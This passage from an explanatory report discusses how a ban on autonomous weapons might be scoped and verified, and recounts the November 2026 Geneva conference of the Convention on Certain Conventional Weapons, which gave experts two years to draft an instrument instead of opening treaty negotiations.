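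A partial ban would be easier to check if it were based on features inspectors can see, such as the lack of a radio link to an operator. But it would miss a drone that carries an antenna and never uses it, and it could include an ordinary cruise missile that flies to a fixed target without one.

A ban's scope matters as much as its verification. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The prohibition on targeting people would not cover two drone swarms shooting at each other, because their targets are machines. The ban on unpredictable weapons might cover them, if predictability were judged against unknown opponents as well as on a test range. Otherwise, a treaty would affect a flash war mainly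 through its restrictions on time, area and supervision, which get much less public attention than the ban.

### What governments decided in autumn 2026

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution in which, by the Red Cross's count, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Whether to start them was up to the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Those countries met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their five-yearly conference.

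More preparatory work had been done than in earlier years. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for one year of negotiations on a new protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed negotiations.

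About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (WAMC, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

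Early on 21 November, the countries instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the group can now draft rules but any party can still refuse to make them law.

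International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. These duties don't limit how strongly one side's machines may respond to the other's. For example, two swarms could escalate over an empty sea without harming any civilians.

Countries that want binding rules sooner could write a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of that treaty and could stay out of this one. Members would still restrain their own systems in any encounter with a country that hadn't joined.
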